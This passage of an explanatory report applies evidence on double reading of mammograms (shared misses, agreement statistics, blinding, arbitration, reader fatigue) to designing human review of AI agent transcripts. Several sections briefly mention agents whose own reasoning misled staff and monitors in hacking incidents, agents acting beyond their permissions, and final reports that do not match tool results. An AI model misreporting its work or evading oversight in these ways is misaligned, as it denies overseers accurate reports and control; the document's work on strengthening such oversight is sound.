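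This can happen without the two readers influencing each other, just because some cancers are harder to see than others. Suppose any reader has a 95% chance of flagging a cancer that is obvious and a 5% chance of flagging one that is faint, and half the cancers are of each kind. Each reader then catches 50% overall, and the formula predicts that both will miss 25%. But both will actually miss hardly any of the obvious cancers and about 90% of the faint ones, or 45% of the total. The observed figure in the English data was 44%.

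The corrected formula has one more term:

share missed by both = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) + *C*

Here *C* is the covariance between the two readers' misses. It is zero when their errors are independent and grows the more they tend to miss the same cases. In the English data it is 0.20, almost as large as the 0.24 joint miss rate that independent errors would produce. We can't tell from the verdicts alone how much of *C* comes from faint evidence and how much from bad habits the readers share.

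### Cancers that were not yet visible

Many of the 2,464 shared misses were not reading errors, because a cancer that doctors find at the next round may have been invisible or absent three years earlier. Counting such cancers as misses makes both readers look worse and their misses look more alike.

The Norwegian reviews of old mammograms give a rough correction. Hovda and colleagues judged that 22% of the cancers found at a later screen had been clearly visible two years earlier. *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* (Tsuruda, Hovda and colleagues, 2020) covers 788 invasive interval cancers from the same project. The panels saw clear signs of 28% on the earlier images, minimal signs of 32% and no signs of 39%. In the English data, cancers from the next round outnumbered interval cancers by about three to one, and weighting the two Norwegian figures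 for clear signs in that ratio gives about 23%. Applying that share to the 2,464 women gives about 580 whose cancers both readers missed despite clear signs.

Only about 170 would remain under the stricter English standard, which classes 7% of interval cancers as clear misses. The table compares the three ways of counting. In it, a cancer counts as visible if at least one reader flagged it.

| Shared misses counted | Number | Expected if independent | First reader's misses caught by second | Expected if independent |
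|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,464 | 1,344 | 12% | 52% |
| Clearly visible by the Norwegian standard | about 580 | about 195 | 37% | 79% |
| Clearly visible by the English standard | about 170 | about 60 | 66% | 88% |

The 12% therefore greatly understates how much a second reader can help with visible cancers, but the size of the understatement depends on which signs we decide a reader should have caught. Under every definition of a visible cancer, readers miss the same cancers more often than they would if their misses were independent.

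These estimates are rough. Norway screens every two years, so its proportions may not fit English women. The panels also judged with hindsight. Some readers may have flagged a woman because of a harmless spot and been right only by chance when a cancer appeared later. The records also lack next-screen results for 11% of the women, so the count probably leaves out some cancers that both readers missed.

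The Dutch series falls in the middle. Its first reader missed 250 known cancers, and the second reader caught 82 (33%) of them. Coolen and colleagues counted interval cancers but not cancers found in the next screening round, so the 250 include fewer that were impossible to see.

Unlike a cancer, a failure that occurred during a run will not become more visible over the next three years. But some failures may leave no evidence in the log, for example if an agent acts through a program whose activity nobody recorded. The share of such failures is unknown, so the 12% figure from England should not serve as an estimate for transcript reviewers.

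Without a counterpart to cancer follow-up, transcript teams would know only how many failures both reviewers flagged and how many each flagged alone. If errors were independent, these three numbers would be enough to estimate the rest:

shared misses = (first only × second only) / both

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. For the English data, this method gives 211 × 338 / 2,564, or about 28 shared misses. Even the strict English standard implies about six times as many. When both reviewers find the same failures hard to spot, the method underestimates how many they both missed, and a large overlap between their flags is weak evidence that they have found nearly everything.

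### Cohen's kappa and Gwet's coefficient

Teams often report how well two reviewers agree instead of how much they miss. Percentage agreement has the same weakness as overall accuracy when targets are rare, since two people who each flag almost nothing will agree on nearly every case. Cohen's kappa, the most common statistic for the purpose, tries to remove the agreement that chance would produce:

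kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A Cohen's kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement is how often two readers would agree if each flagged cases at random, at their own usual rate. At subsequent screens in the English data, the readers flagged 3.90% and 3.61% of women. Flagging at random at those rates, they would agree on 92.77% of women, almost always by both passing them. The actual readers agreed on 97.24%, which gives a kappa of (97.24 − 92.77) / (100 − 92.77), or 0.62.

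As flags become rarer, the agreement expected by chance approaches 100%, which leaves readers very little room to exceed it. A few disagreements then lower kappa sharply. Suppose two reviewers agree on 90% of 1,000 transcripts. Kappa is 0.80 if each flags half the transcripts, but 0.11 if each flags only 6%.

Gwet's coefficient has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. It assumes that agreement by luck arises mainly in cases where the readers are guessing, and that guessing is uncommon when nearly all the verdicts are the same. With *q* as the average share of cases that the two readers flag,

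chance agreement = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Chance agreement is 50% when readers flag half the cases, and it falls towards zero as flags become rare. For the English readers, *q* is 3.76% and chance agreement is 7.2%, so the coefficient is 0.97.

Quinn and colleagues show how much the choice matters:

| Women | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 93.6% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
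| Subsequent screen | 97.2% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Subsequent screen, with cancer | 90.2% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Subsequent screen, without cancer | 97.4% | 0.51 | 0.97 |

Readers agree more often at subsequent screens, when they have earlier images for comparison, but kappa is no higher. Kappa is also higher for women with cancer than for women without it, although the percentage agreement is lower. Readers flagged about half the women with cancer and only about 3% of the others, so the chance agreement calculated by Cohen's method was far higher for women without cancer. Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening and for comparisons between groups with different prevalence.

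Their case against such comparisons is strong, but a high Gwet's coefficient can mislead in another way, because agreement on the easy normal cases counts in full. At subsequent screens, at least one reader flagged 16,208 women, and both flagged only 46% of them, although the coefficient was 0.97. In the invented example with 6% flagged, both reviewers flag the same 10 transcripts and each flags another 50 alone. Gwet's coefficient is 0.89, even though they hardly agree on which transcripts are suspicious.

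Neither statistic treats a shared miss as an error. The English readers agreed on 5,028 of the 5,577 women with cancer, but both passed 2,464 of those 5,028. Reports of agreement on transcripts (see "How far people and models agree on agent transcripts") should therefore give four counts: transcripts flagged by both reviewers, by the first only, by the second only and by neither. Others can then calculate the overlap in flags and whichever agreement coefficient they prefer.

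### Making two reviewers' misses less alike

Another reviewer is unlikely to catch a failure that left almost no evidence in the transcript. Shared misses are avoidable when the evidence is there but both reviewers skip it or explain it away for the same reason. Pairing reviewers who differ in training, instructions or reading order might prevent some of these misses. Radiology screening offers some evidence on training and reading order, but very little on instructions.

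The best case for different training comes from an older Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009). Two radiographers read 106,093 mammograms before two radiologists did, and the radiologists did not know what the radiographers had concluded. The radiographers flagged 713 women whom the radiologists then passed, and 64 of those women had cancer. Radiologists found 36 of these cancers when they reviewed the radiographers' flags, and the other 28 surfaced later. The study's sensitivities imply that the two radiologists had missed about 240 cancers, so the radiographers had flagged roughly a quarter of them.

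This is consistent with the idea that people with different training notice different things, but doesn't establish it. The radiographers also added two readers, and two more radiologists might have caught as many cancers. The radiographers also flagged on weaker evidence, with about 11 flags for each of the 64 cancers.

A second reader's skill may matter more than how much their background differs from the first reader's. In the same study, the eight radiologists' sensitivities ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. Two of the eight specialised in breast imaging, and they made 25 of the 37 finds that only a second radiologist made. A team with one excellent reviewer might gain more by giving that person the second reading than by looking for someone with an unusual background.

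Pairing readers by their track records has not done better than random pairing so far. *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms* (Gommers, Abbey and colleagues, 2023) analysed 3.6 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. It sorted readers by how many cancers they found and how many women they flagged, then compared pairs of similar readers, pairs of opposite readers and random pairs. In England, random pairing gave 9.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations and the six deliberate strategies gave 8.9 to 9.4. No difference was significant in any country.

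Some pairs performed better than others, but every reader has to work with someone, so a strategy that creates strong pairs tends to create weak ones too. The track records also don't show whether two readers miss the same cancers. Gommers and colleagues suggest pairing readers who are good at different types of finding, such as calcium deposits and soft-tissue lumps. They could not test the idea because only one pair had read each examination.

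In screening, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also found no significant difference in cancer detection when the second reader took the batch in a different order, as "Reader fatigue: the English trial of reading order" describes. That result concerns the order of short cases, so it leaves open whether two people should read one long transcript in different orders. The argument for variety seems stronger there, because if both reviewers read the beginning and end closely and skim the rest, they will both miss a failure in the middle. One reviewer could work backwards from the final result, or each could begin with a different part of the run.

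Giving reviewers different instructions might also help, though none of the studies above tested it for this purpose. One reviewer could compare each action with the permissions the agent had, while another checks the agent's final report against the results of its tool calls. Narrow instructions may make each reviewer more likely to miss other failures, so both should still flag any failure they notice.

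Instructions could also have the second reviewer read only the tool calls and their results, record a verdict, and then read the agent's reasoning. The agent's own account of events misled both staff and monitors in Anthropic's hacking incidents, and a reviewer working in this order would be less likely to accept such an account unchecked. This too is an inference, which a team could test by giving half its second reviewers the full transcript and half the version without reasoning, then counting how many known failures each group catches that the first reviewer missed.

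## Independent reading against consensus reading

The gain from a second reader also depends on whether the programme lets that reader see the first reader's verdict and on how it resolves disagreements. People often confuse these choices because "independent reading" can refer to either, but a programme can combine them in any way. In the Dutch series of 99,013 examinations, the second reader was blinded and either reader could recall a woman. Many English centres differ on both points. Of five UK services described in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, four let the second reader see the first verdict in 2015–16, and all five used arbitration.

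Programmes settle disagreements in four main ways:

- **Either reader:** they recall the woman if one reader flags her.
- **Both readers:** they recall her only if both flag her.
- **Third reader:** another reader decides alone.
- **Consensus:** the two readers, or a larger panel, discuss the case and decide together.

The effect of each rule follows from a simple formula:

share of women recalled = *B* + *uD*

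*B* is the share of women whom both readers flag, *D* is the share whom only one flags, and *u* is the share of disagreements that end in a recall. The value of *u* is 1 if either reader's flag is enough for a recall and 0 if both must flag. It is in between if a third reader or a panel settles disagreements, which works well when *u* is high for women with cancer and low for everyone else.

### Copied recalls in England

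*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,119,191 women from the English trial of reading order. The screening software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second reader by showing only the word "Entered", and it did so for 34% of the women. All the centres used arbitration for disagreements.

| | Second reader blinded | Not blinded |
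|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| Flagged by first reader | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| First reader's flags that the second reader rejected | 38.6% | 33.0% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% |

Cooper and colleagues then modelled the second reader's decision, adjusting for the woman's age and differences between readers and centres. When the first reader had flagged a woman at her first screen, the second reader agreed 69.8% of the time if blinded and 74.7% if not. When the first reader had passed her, the second flagged her about 2.3% of the time either way. Second readers therefore seem to have copied some flags, but there is no sign that they copied passes. A lower threshold for flagging at the unblinded centres would not explain this, because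 second readers there should then also have flagged more of the women whom first readers had passed.

Copying matters because most centres send only disagreements to arbitration. If a blinded second reader rejects a false alarm, a colleague reviews the case and may dismiss it. If the second reader copies the flag instead, the woman is sent for further tests without that review. In the formula, copying moves her from *D* to *B*. First readers flagged 39,407 women in the unblinded group, so if copying explains the whole gap in rejected flags, about 2,200 women missed arbitration because of it.

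It is much less certain that blinding improved the positive predictive value. First readers also flagged fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though they gave their verdicts before the second reader did. The paper's counts imply that 15.8% of first readers' flags were cancers in the blinded group, compared with 14.5% in the unblinded group. In both groups, the number of final recalls was 78% of the number of first-reader flags. The gap between the groups was therefore about as large among first readers as in the final results, and differences between centres could account for most of it.

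Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that blinded centres may have more experienced readers or serve different women, or that first readers may flag differently when they expect a colleague to see their verdict. At six centres that used both methods, the odds of recall were still about 12% lower with blinding. That comparison removes some of the differences between centres, but the readers chose when to blind, so blinding was not randomised. Cancer detection did not clearly differ in either analysis.

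### Alternate months in the Netherlands

A Dutch study, *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (2014), gives better evidence about cause because the same screening region switched between blinded and unblinded second readings every month. The study covers 87,487 mammograms from July 2009 to July 2011. The region recalled every woman whom either reader flagged.

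Sensitivity was 83% with blinding and 76% without it. For every 1,000 women screened, blinding led to 0.9 more cancers detected at screening, 0.6 fewer interval cancers and 4.4 more recalls. That is about five extra recalls for each extra cancer detected, compared with 7.5 from adding a second reader in the later Dutch series.

Under the either-reader rule *u* is 1, so a woman flagged by the first reader is recalled whatever the second reader does, and copied recalls cannot explain this result. The readers must have flagged fewer women in the unblinded months. Most likely, second readers became less willing to flag a woman when they saw that the first reader had passed her, although first readers may also have changed their behaviour.

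Figures for 84,927 mammograms from the same period support the first explanation. Readers disagreed on 57% of recalls with blinding and 29% without. Recalls that only one reader recommended fell from 1.9% of all women with blinding to 0.8% without, while recalls that both recommended rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%. More of the disagreements disappeared than became agreements.

The English data show no such reluctance. This may be because an English second reader who contradicts a pass sends the case to arbitration, whereas a Dutch one sent the woman straight to hospital and may have wanted to be surer first. Neither study tested this explanation. Transcript teams should still take the Dutch result seriously, because missing a failure when a reviewer suppresses a flag is worse than wasting time on a copied flag.

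### What a third reader takes away

The Dutch researchers also asked how arbitration would have affected those 84,927 screenings. A third radiologist, unaware of the outcome, reviewed each disagreement and decided whether to recall the woman (summarised in Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017, *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*).

| Second reader | Disagreements | Women recalled | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Cancers found per 1,000 |
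|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | All recalled | 3.4% | 83.2% | 22.3% | 7.5 |
| Blinded | Third reader decides | 2.2% | 76.0% | 31.2% | 6.8 |
| Not blinded | All recalled | 2.8% | 76.0% | 23.2% | 6.6 |
| Not blinded | Third reader decides | 2.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% | 6.3 |

The two Dutch studies are easy to confuse because both have sensitivities of 83% and 76%. In the blinding study, sensitivity was 76% when second readers could see the first verdict. In the arbitration study, second readers could not see it, and sensitivity was 76% after a third reader rejected some of their correct flags.

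With blinded readers, arbitration would have avoided about 17 recalls for each cancer it missed. The women in this study had all been recalled already, so the third reader's decisions did not affect their care. A radiologist might be more cautious when the decision does affect a patient's care.

The table also supports blinding readers even when a programme wants few recalls. Blinded reading with a third reader has the same sensitivity as unblinded reading without one, but recalls 2.2% of women rather than 2.8%. An arbiter who can see both verdicts and the images seems to be better at removing false alarms than a second reader who defers to the first. Blinding does require more arbitration, since blinded readers left more than twice as many disagreements to settle.

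In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues examined a compromise in which the third reader judged only disagreements over low-suspicion findings, and the programme recalled all other women flagged by either reader. With blinded readers, recalls would have fallen from 3.4% to 2.8% and sensitivity from 83.2% to 81.2%, though the drop in sensitivity could be chance. That is roughly 30 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed, so low-suspicion disagreements look like the best place to save effort.

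### Consensus meetings in Norway

In Norway, two radiologists score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer) without seeing each other's scores. If either gives a score of 2 or higher, they discuss the case at a consensus meeting, and they consult a third radiologist if they cannot agree. According to Hackney and colleagues, they cannot dismiss a case scored 3 or higher at the meeting unless the radiologist who gave that score consents.

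*Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers 1,033,870 screenings. In 5.3% of them, one radiologist gave a score of 1 and the other gave 2 or more. These screenings accounted for 1,326 (23.6%) of the 5,611 cancers found. A rule requiring both radiologists to flag a case would have missed all 1,326.

The meetings dismissed 40,312 cases, made up of 67% of the disagreements and 18% of the cases that both radiologists had flagged. Doctors later diagnosed 117 interval cancers among the dismissed cases, or 2.9 per 1,000, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 among women whom both radiologists had passed. Despite this higher rate, dismissed cases accounted for only 6.5% of the programme's interval cancers.

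The later Norwegian study by Martiniussen and colleagues has a less favourable result. Dismissed cases accounted for 12.8% of interval cancers (again 117, by coincidence), and the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high after a dismissal as when both radiologists had passed the case. The cancers in dismissed cases were about as advanced as those that both radiologists had passed, with a median diameter of 20 mm compared with 19 mm and a similar share that had spread to the lymph nodes.

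The same study gives an idea of how well the meetings distinguished cancers from false alarms. The meetings covered 35,818 disagreements and led to the recall of 8,810 women, 697 of whom had cancer. Another 340 cancers were found among the women who were not recalled, either before or at the next screening. If all 340 were already detectable at the original screening, the meetings led to recall in 67% of the disagreements that involved cancer and 23% of those that did not.

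The 67% is probably too low. Martiniussen and colleagues point out that the later cancer may not be the finding that raised suspicion, and could even be in the other breast. They cite an earlier review of women recalled and then cleared, in which only 43% of the later interval cancers matched the original finding. Applying that share to the 340 cancers would raise the 67% to about 83%.

### Panels in Ireland and the Netherlands

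Other programmes bring in people who did not do the first reading. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, followed 65,779 women and recorded 332 disagreements between the two readers. The readers settled 149 of these by discussion, and a panel of three radiologists judged the other 183. The panel members did not know each other's verdicts, and one vote was enough for a recall.

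In Ireland, three to five radiologists, often including one or both of the original readers, discuss each disagreement. A single member can insist on a recall after the discussion. *Arbitration and Consenus in a National Breast Screening Program* (Shaw, Flanagan and colleagues, 2007) reported on 128,569 screenings under this rule.

| | Dutch panel | Irish panel | Norwegian meetings (later study) |
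|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements considered | 183 | 1,351 | 35,818 |
| Women recalled | 89 (49%) | 617 (46%) | 8,810 (25%) |
| Cancers found among them | 20 | 72 | 697 |
| Women dismissed | 94 | 734 | 27,008 |
| Later cancers among them | 3 | 9 | 340 |
| Dismissals per later cancer | 31 | 82 | 79 |

The last row shows how many extra recalls the programme would have needed to find one more cancer, assuming every later cancer was already detectable. By that measure, the Irish and Norwegian groups had few missed cancers relative to the number of recalls avoided. However, the three columns are not directly comparable. A Norwegian score of 2 means "probably benign", so Norwegian meetings consider much weaker suspicions than the panels do. In addition, the Dutch count includes only cancers at the site of the original disagreement, while the Norwegian count includes any cancer.

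A later review of 187,333 Irish screenings found a similar pattern, according to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*. Panels recalled 40% of the women they discussed, and these women had 9.4% of all the cancers diagnosed. The researchers warned that records of interval cancers were poor, which makes it hard to know how many cancers the panels dismissed.

### The American comparison

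Only one of these studies directly compares independent and consensus reading, and its design is weak. *Fewer Recalls With Consensus Double Read Mammograms*, in Oncology NEWS International, describes the study, which Susan Harvey and colleagues at the University of Vermont presented in 2002. Either radiologist could recall a woman under independent reading, while consensus reading required both to agree on the findings and the recall, with a third reviewing the case if they disagreed.

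| | Independent | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 25,369 | 15,985 |
| Period | 18 months | 10 months |
| Women recalled | 14.2% | 13.2% |
| Cancers found | 143 | 103 |
| Cancers that the second reader added | 11 | 10 |

The researchers concluded that consensus reading found slightly more cancers with fewer recalls. The lower recall rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the independent readings came from an earlier study, and nobody randomly assigned women to a reading method. The women, the radiologists or their habits may have changed since then. The claim about cancers has even less support because it is based on comparing 10 extra cancers with 11.

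The study also changed two things at once. Readers had to reach a joint verdict, and one reader's flag was no longer enough for a recall. The stricter rule could have lowered recalls even without discussion.

### Panels against single arbiters

Hackney and colleagues reviewed 26 papers and found none that compared a single third reader with a panel. The review found no evidence that panels miss fewer cancers, though some centres prefer them for that reason. It also notes that in discussion a dominant reader can sway the others, and people may say what they think the group wants to hear. Panels do give readers a chance to learn from difficult cases, which is a good reason to hold them even if they are no more accurate.

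A group can also combine its opinions without discussion. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, pooled the separate verdicts of radiologists who had judged the same mammograms. Under a majority rule, the group recalls a woman if more than half its members flag her. Under a quorum rule, it recalls her if the number of flags reaches a threshold set using earlier cases. Both rules caught more cancers than single radiologists did, with fewer false alarms. The gains grew with group size, though Hackney and colleagues note that they were marginal beyond nine readers.

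This test used 182 cases and had no effect on patients, and few programmes could afford nine readers per woman. Still, it shows that a group can outperform its individual members without any of them persuading the others. The group benefits because its readers make different errors, and discussing cases before giving verdicts could make those errors more alike.

Discussion can still be useful after each reader has reached a verdict. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* had radiologists read chest X-rays alone and then discuss their disagreements, many of which they resolved within two rounds. They disagreed because one reader had overlooked something, the readers had different thresholds, or they gave different names to the same finding. An oversight is easy to correct once a colleague points to the spot. Readers with different thresholds need a rule about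 how much evidence is enough, rather than persuasion by a colleague.

### Which arrangement to use for transcripts

If misses matter most to a screening programme, the evidence favours blinded readers and a recall whenever either reader flags a case. If false alarms are the bigger problem, it favours blinded readers and arbitration. Unblinded reading reduces arbitration work, but in the Dutch figures it is not the best option for either aim.

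The earlier example of 10,000 transcripts with 10 failures shows what each rule might mean for a review team. Suppose two blinded reviewers each have the same 70% sensitivity and 3% false alarm rate as before, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that when they disagree, a third reviewer upholds 67% of correct flags and 23% of false ones, the same rates as in the Norwegian meetings.

| Rule for escalation | Failures found, of 10 | False alarms escalated | Third readings |
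|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer flags | 9.1 | about 590 | 0 |
| Both reviewers flag | 4.9 | about 9 | 0 |
| Third reviewer settles disagreements | 7.7 | about 145 | about 590 |

Real reviewers' errors will overlap, so the either-reviewer rule would probably find fewer than 9.1. Arbitration saves about 445 escalations here but requires nearly 590 extra readings, so it saves time only if investigating a transcript takes longer than reading it a third time. In screening, a 1999 British study summarised by Hackney and colleagues put the cost of a third reading at £1 and of a woman's further tests at £101. With transcripts, a careful third reading may be most of the investigation. If so, a team looking for rare and serious failures should escalate a transcript if either reviewer flags it, and keep arbitration for weak suspicions or minor failures.

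None of these studies tested reviewers who discuss a transcript before recording their own verdicts. The evidence on blinding gives good reason to avoid such discussion, because a conversation reveals at least as much as a recorded verdict. A reviewer who hears that a colleague found nothing may drop a suspicion, as the Dutch second readers appear to have done. The team would also have only a joint verdict, and could not count how many failures each reviewer had flagged independently.

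Reviewers can keep most of the benefits of discussion by judging each transcript independently first. Each reviewer records a verdict, a suspicion score and the passages they are based on, and the team locks these records before anyone compares notes. The reviewers then discuss only the transcripts on which they disagree. If one has overlooked a tool call on page 300, the other can point to it. If they disagree about whether an action was unauthorised, the team should clarify its definition and apply it to later transcripts too. The team records the final decision in a separate field to preserve the original verdicts.

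The Norwegian rule on stronger suspicions would also be useful in transcript review. A reviewer who is fairly sure of a serious failure should be able to stop colleagues from dismissing it, which limits the influence of anyone more senior or confident. The same rule makes sense when a panel judges flags from an AI monitor, which "Readers who are shown the machine's verdict" covers.

Teams should also recheck some of the transcripts they dismiss. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest that women whose cases were dismissed be screened again after one year rather than two, because their risk is higher than average. A review team could give a sample of dismissed transcripts to a new reviewer who does not know that anyone flagged them. This would show how often reviewers dismiss a correct flag, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

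## Reader fatigue: the English trial of reading order

If readers miss more as they tire, two people who read a batch in the same order will be tired when they reach the same cases. They may then miss the same cancers, which is what double reading is meant to prevent. In a trial of more than a million women, researchers in England tested a simple remedy, having the second reader start from the other end of the batch.

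### The vigilance decrement

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as time on task grows. According to a 2024 analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, the first evidence came from radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Norman Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also declined after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes.

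Later experiments found a steeper decline when events come quickly, the signals are faint and the task relies heavily on working memory. Regulators have based rules on this decline. Staff who examine cervical screening samples in England were told to take a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European airport baggage screeners take one every 20 to 30 minutes.

Most of the evidence behind these rules comes from volunteers who knew that nobody would be harmed if they missed something. Medline, a database of medical research, lists 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four that followed people doing real work.

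### Reading the batch from opposite ends

The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, explains that if the second reader works in reverse order, the two readers will be tired when reading different women's mammograms, so the more alert reader can catch what the other misses.

The trial covered 37,688 batches. When a reader opened one, the software randomly chose one of four arrangements: both readers forwards, both backwards, or one in each direction, with either reader going backwards. Because some pairs both read backwards, a reader working in reverse could not tell whether the colleague was doing the same. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported the following results in 2016:

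| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

Reading order made no significant difference to any of these outcomes. Disagreements did not become more common, though they should have if alert readers had been catching what tired colleagues missed. The researchers also found no benefit in younger women, in the first and last five cases of a batch, in batches read later in the day, or at the 16 centres that blinded the second reader. The mammograms of about 13% of the women in the opposite-order group were not read as planned, which would have slightly diluted any effect.

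The trial is good evidence that reversing the order is not worth the trouble in English screening. It is much weaker evidence that readers don't tire. In the same order, the first cases get two fresh readers and the last cases get two tired ones. In opposite orders, the cases at both ends get one of each, so the late cases gain but the early ones lose. If sensitivity falls in a straight line by *d* over the batch, and the readers' misses are otherwise independent, the net gain is small:

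share of cancers saved = *d*² / 6

If sensitivity fell by 10 percentage points within a batch, reading in opposite orders would catch an extra 0.17% of cancers. At about 10 cancers per 1,000 women, that is 10 extra cancers in the opposite-order group. Even if the fall were five times as large but affected only a fifth of the cancers, the gain would be about 50. The trial could not have detected either gain, because its margin of error allows for up to about 240 extra cancers. By this formula, sensitivity would have to fall by around 50 points for all cancers to produce that many.

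To find out whether readers tire, it is more informative to look at how each reader's verdicts change over a session.

### How verdicts change over 200 cases

The trial gave a first indication of how readers' decisions change over a batch. Over 40 cases, the share of women that a single reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, while the reader's cancer detection rate stayed the same. But reading 40 cases takes less than half an hour, which is barely long enough for a vigilance decrement to develop.

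Many readers go straight on to another batch. For the 2024 analysis, the researchers used the time stamps to join a reader's consecutive batches when the break between them was shorter than 20 minutes. They then followed the verdicts of 360 first readers up to the 200th case.

In a similar, earlier study, *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* (2021), the Norwegian researchers Backmann, Larsen and colleagues analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. They counted a pause of 15 minutes as a break. The table gives estimates from the two groups' statistical models. Its English detection rates come from the supplement to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues.

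| | Start of session | 100th case | 200th case |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: women the reader wanted to recall | 4.66% | 3.69% | 3.24% |
| England: cancers the reader caught, per 1,000 women | 7.1 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| England: mean time per case | 73.7 seconds | 60.6 seconds | 55.1 seconds |
| Norway: false alarms, share of readings | 5.4% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Norway: cancers the reader caught, per 1,000 readings | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

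The start of the session is the second case in England and the tenth in Norway.

The English researchers found no significant change in sensitivity and concluded that performance improves over a session, because readers work faster and raise fewer false alarms. Their figures imply that positive predictive value rises from about 15% to 20%. The Norwegian researchers, however, reported a small decrease in sensitivity, from 88.6% at the tenth case to 84.8% at the 200th.

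The English and Norwegian studies reached different conclusions from similar estimates. The number of cancers caught fell by about 9% over the course of 200 cases in England and 10% in Norway. The English fall could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. It also depends on the definition of a break. If only a pause of an hour or more counts, the fall is 4%, and if ten minutes is enough, detection rises slightly. The Norwegian study had nearly three times as many readings, so it could detect a smaller change. The English result therefore doesn't contradict the Norwegian one or rule out a fall in detection among English readers.

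### The threshold-shift explanation

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers could catch fewer cancers over a session because they raise their decision threshold, demanding more evidence before flagging a case, and stop searching each image sooner. They think d′, the measure of how well readers separate cancers from normal cases, stays about the same. Psychologists had proposed the same two changes when targets are rare (see "Why readers miss what they rarely see").

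Readers who raise their threshold would probably miss more cancers, even if they start out flagging weak signs. For example, a reader might start with 70% sensitivity and a 4.0% false alarm rate, close to the English figures. If this reader raised the threshold until false alarms fell to 2.6%, roughly the rate at the 200th case, sensitivity would fall to about 63% under the simple bell-curve model. The reader would then find about a tenth fewer cancers, about the same as the fall in the English estimates.

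The Norwegian figures also fit this explanation. They give a d′ of 2.83 at the tenth case and 2.80 at the 200th, so the radiologists became stricter but hardly any worse at telling cancers from normal tissue.

Whether the change is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. The Norwegian radiologists raised nearly 40 fewer false alarms for each cancer they stopped catching, and the English readers raised about 20 fewer, if their drop in cancer detection was real. A screening programme with two readers might accept that trade-off, particularly as the other reader may catch the cancer.

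Breaks partly undo the shift. After at least eight hours away from reading, English readers wanted to recall about 5% of women at the start of a session. When the researchers counted any pause of 20 minutes or more as a break, the starting rate was 4.7%. Readers therefore flagged more cases after a rest, most of them false alarms. The researchers recommend letting readers judge up to 200 cases in a row if they wish, with few interruptions and with breaks when they choose. Backmann and colleagues give more weight to the missed cancers and suggest batches of 60 to 70.

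### Other explanations for the change

The English trial reversed the reading order of many batches. Readers flagged a smaller share of women and spent less time per case as a session went on, in both the original and the reversed order. Less suspicious mammograms late in the session therefore cannot explain the decline.

Another possibility is that readers who work in long sessions are faster and stricter than others. If so, later positions would contain more of their verdicts, and the average would fall even if no individual reader's behaviour changed during a session. The researchers repeated the analysis using only sessions of at least a given length, and found the same decline each time. They also excluded cases read out of order, such as difficult ones put aside for later, and found that including them made no difference.

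Even after these checks, the result is limited because readers chose when to stop, and those who felt tired after 60 cases could take a break. The verdicts on the 150th case come only from sessions in which the reader was willing to continue, so they provide little evidence of how people would perform if they had to continue.

The Norwegian study is more open to confounding. In the first three cases of a session, radiologists caught 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 3.8 after the 66th case. Backmann and colleagues think that radiographers or first readers sometimes alerted radiologists to suspicious cases, and that the radiologists then read those cases first. The researchers left the first three cases out of their models, but if some obvious cancers were still being moved forward, the later cancers would be fewer and harder to see. The study also lacked data on interval cancers,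 so it counted a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the cancer.

Faster reading explains only part of the Norwegian decline in cancers caught. The median reading time fell from 35 seconds at the tenth case to 23 at the 150th, and the researchers attribute about 17% of the decline to this change.

### Time of day and long workdays

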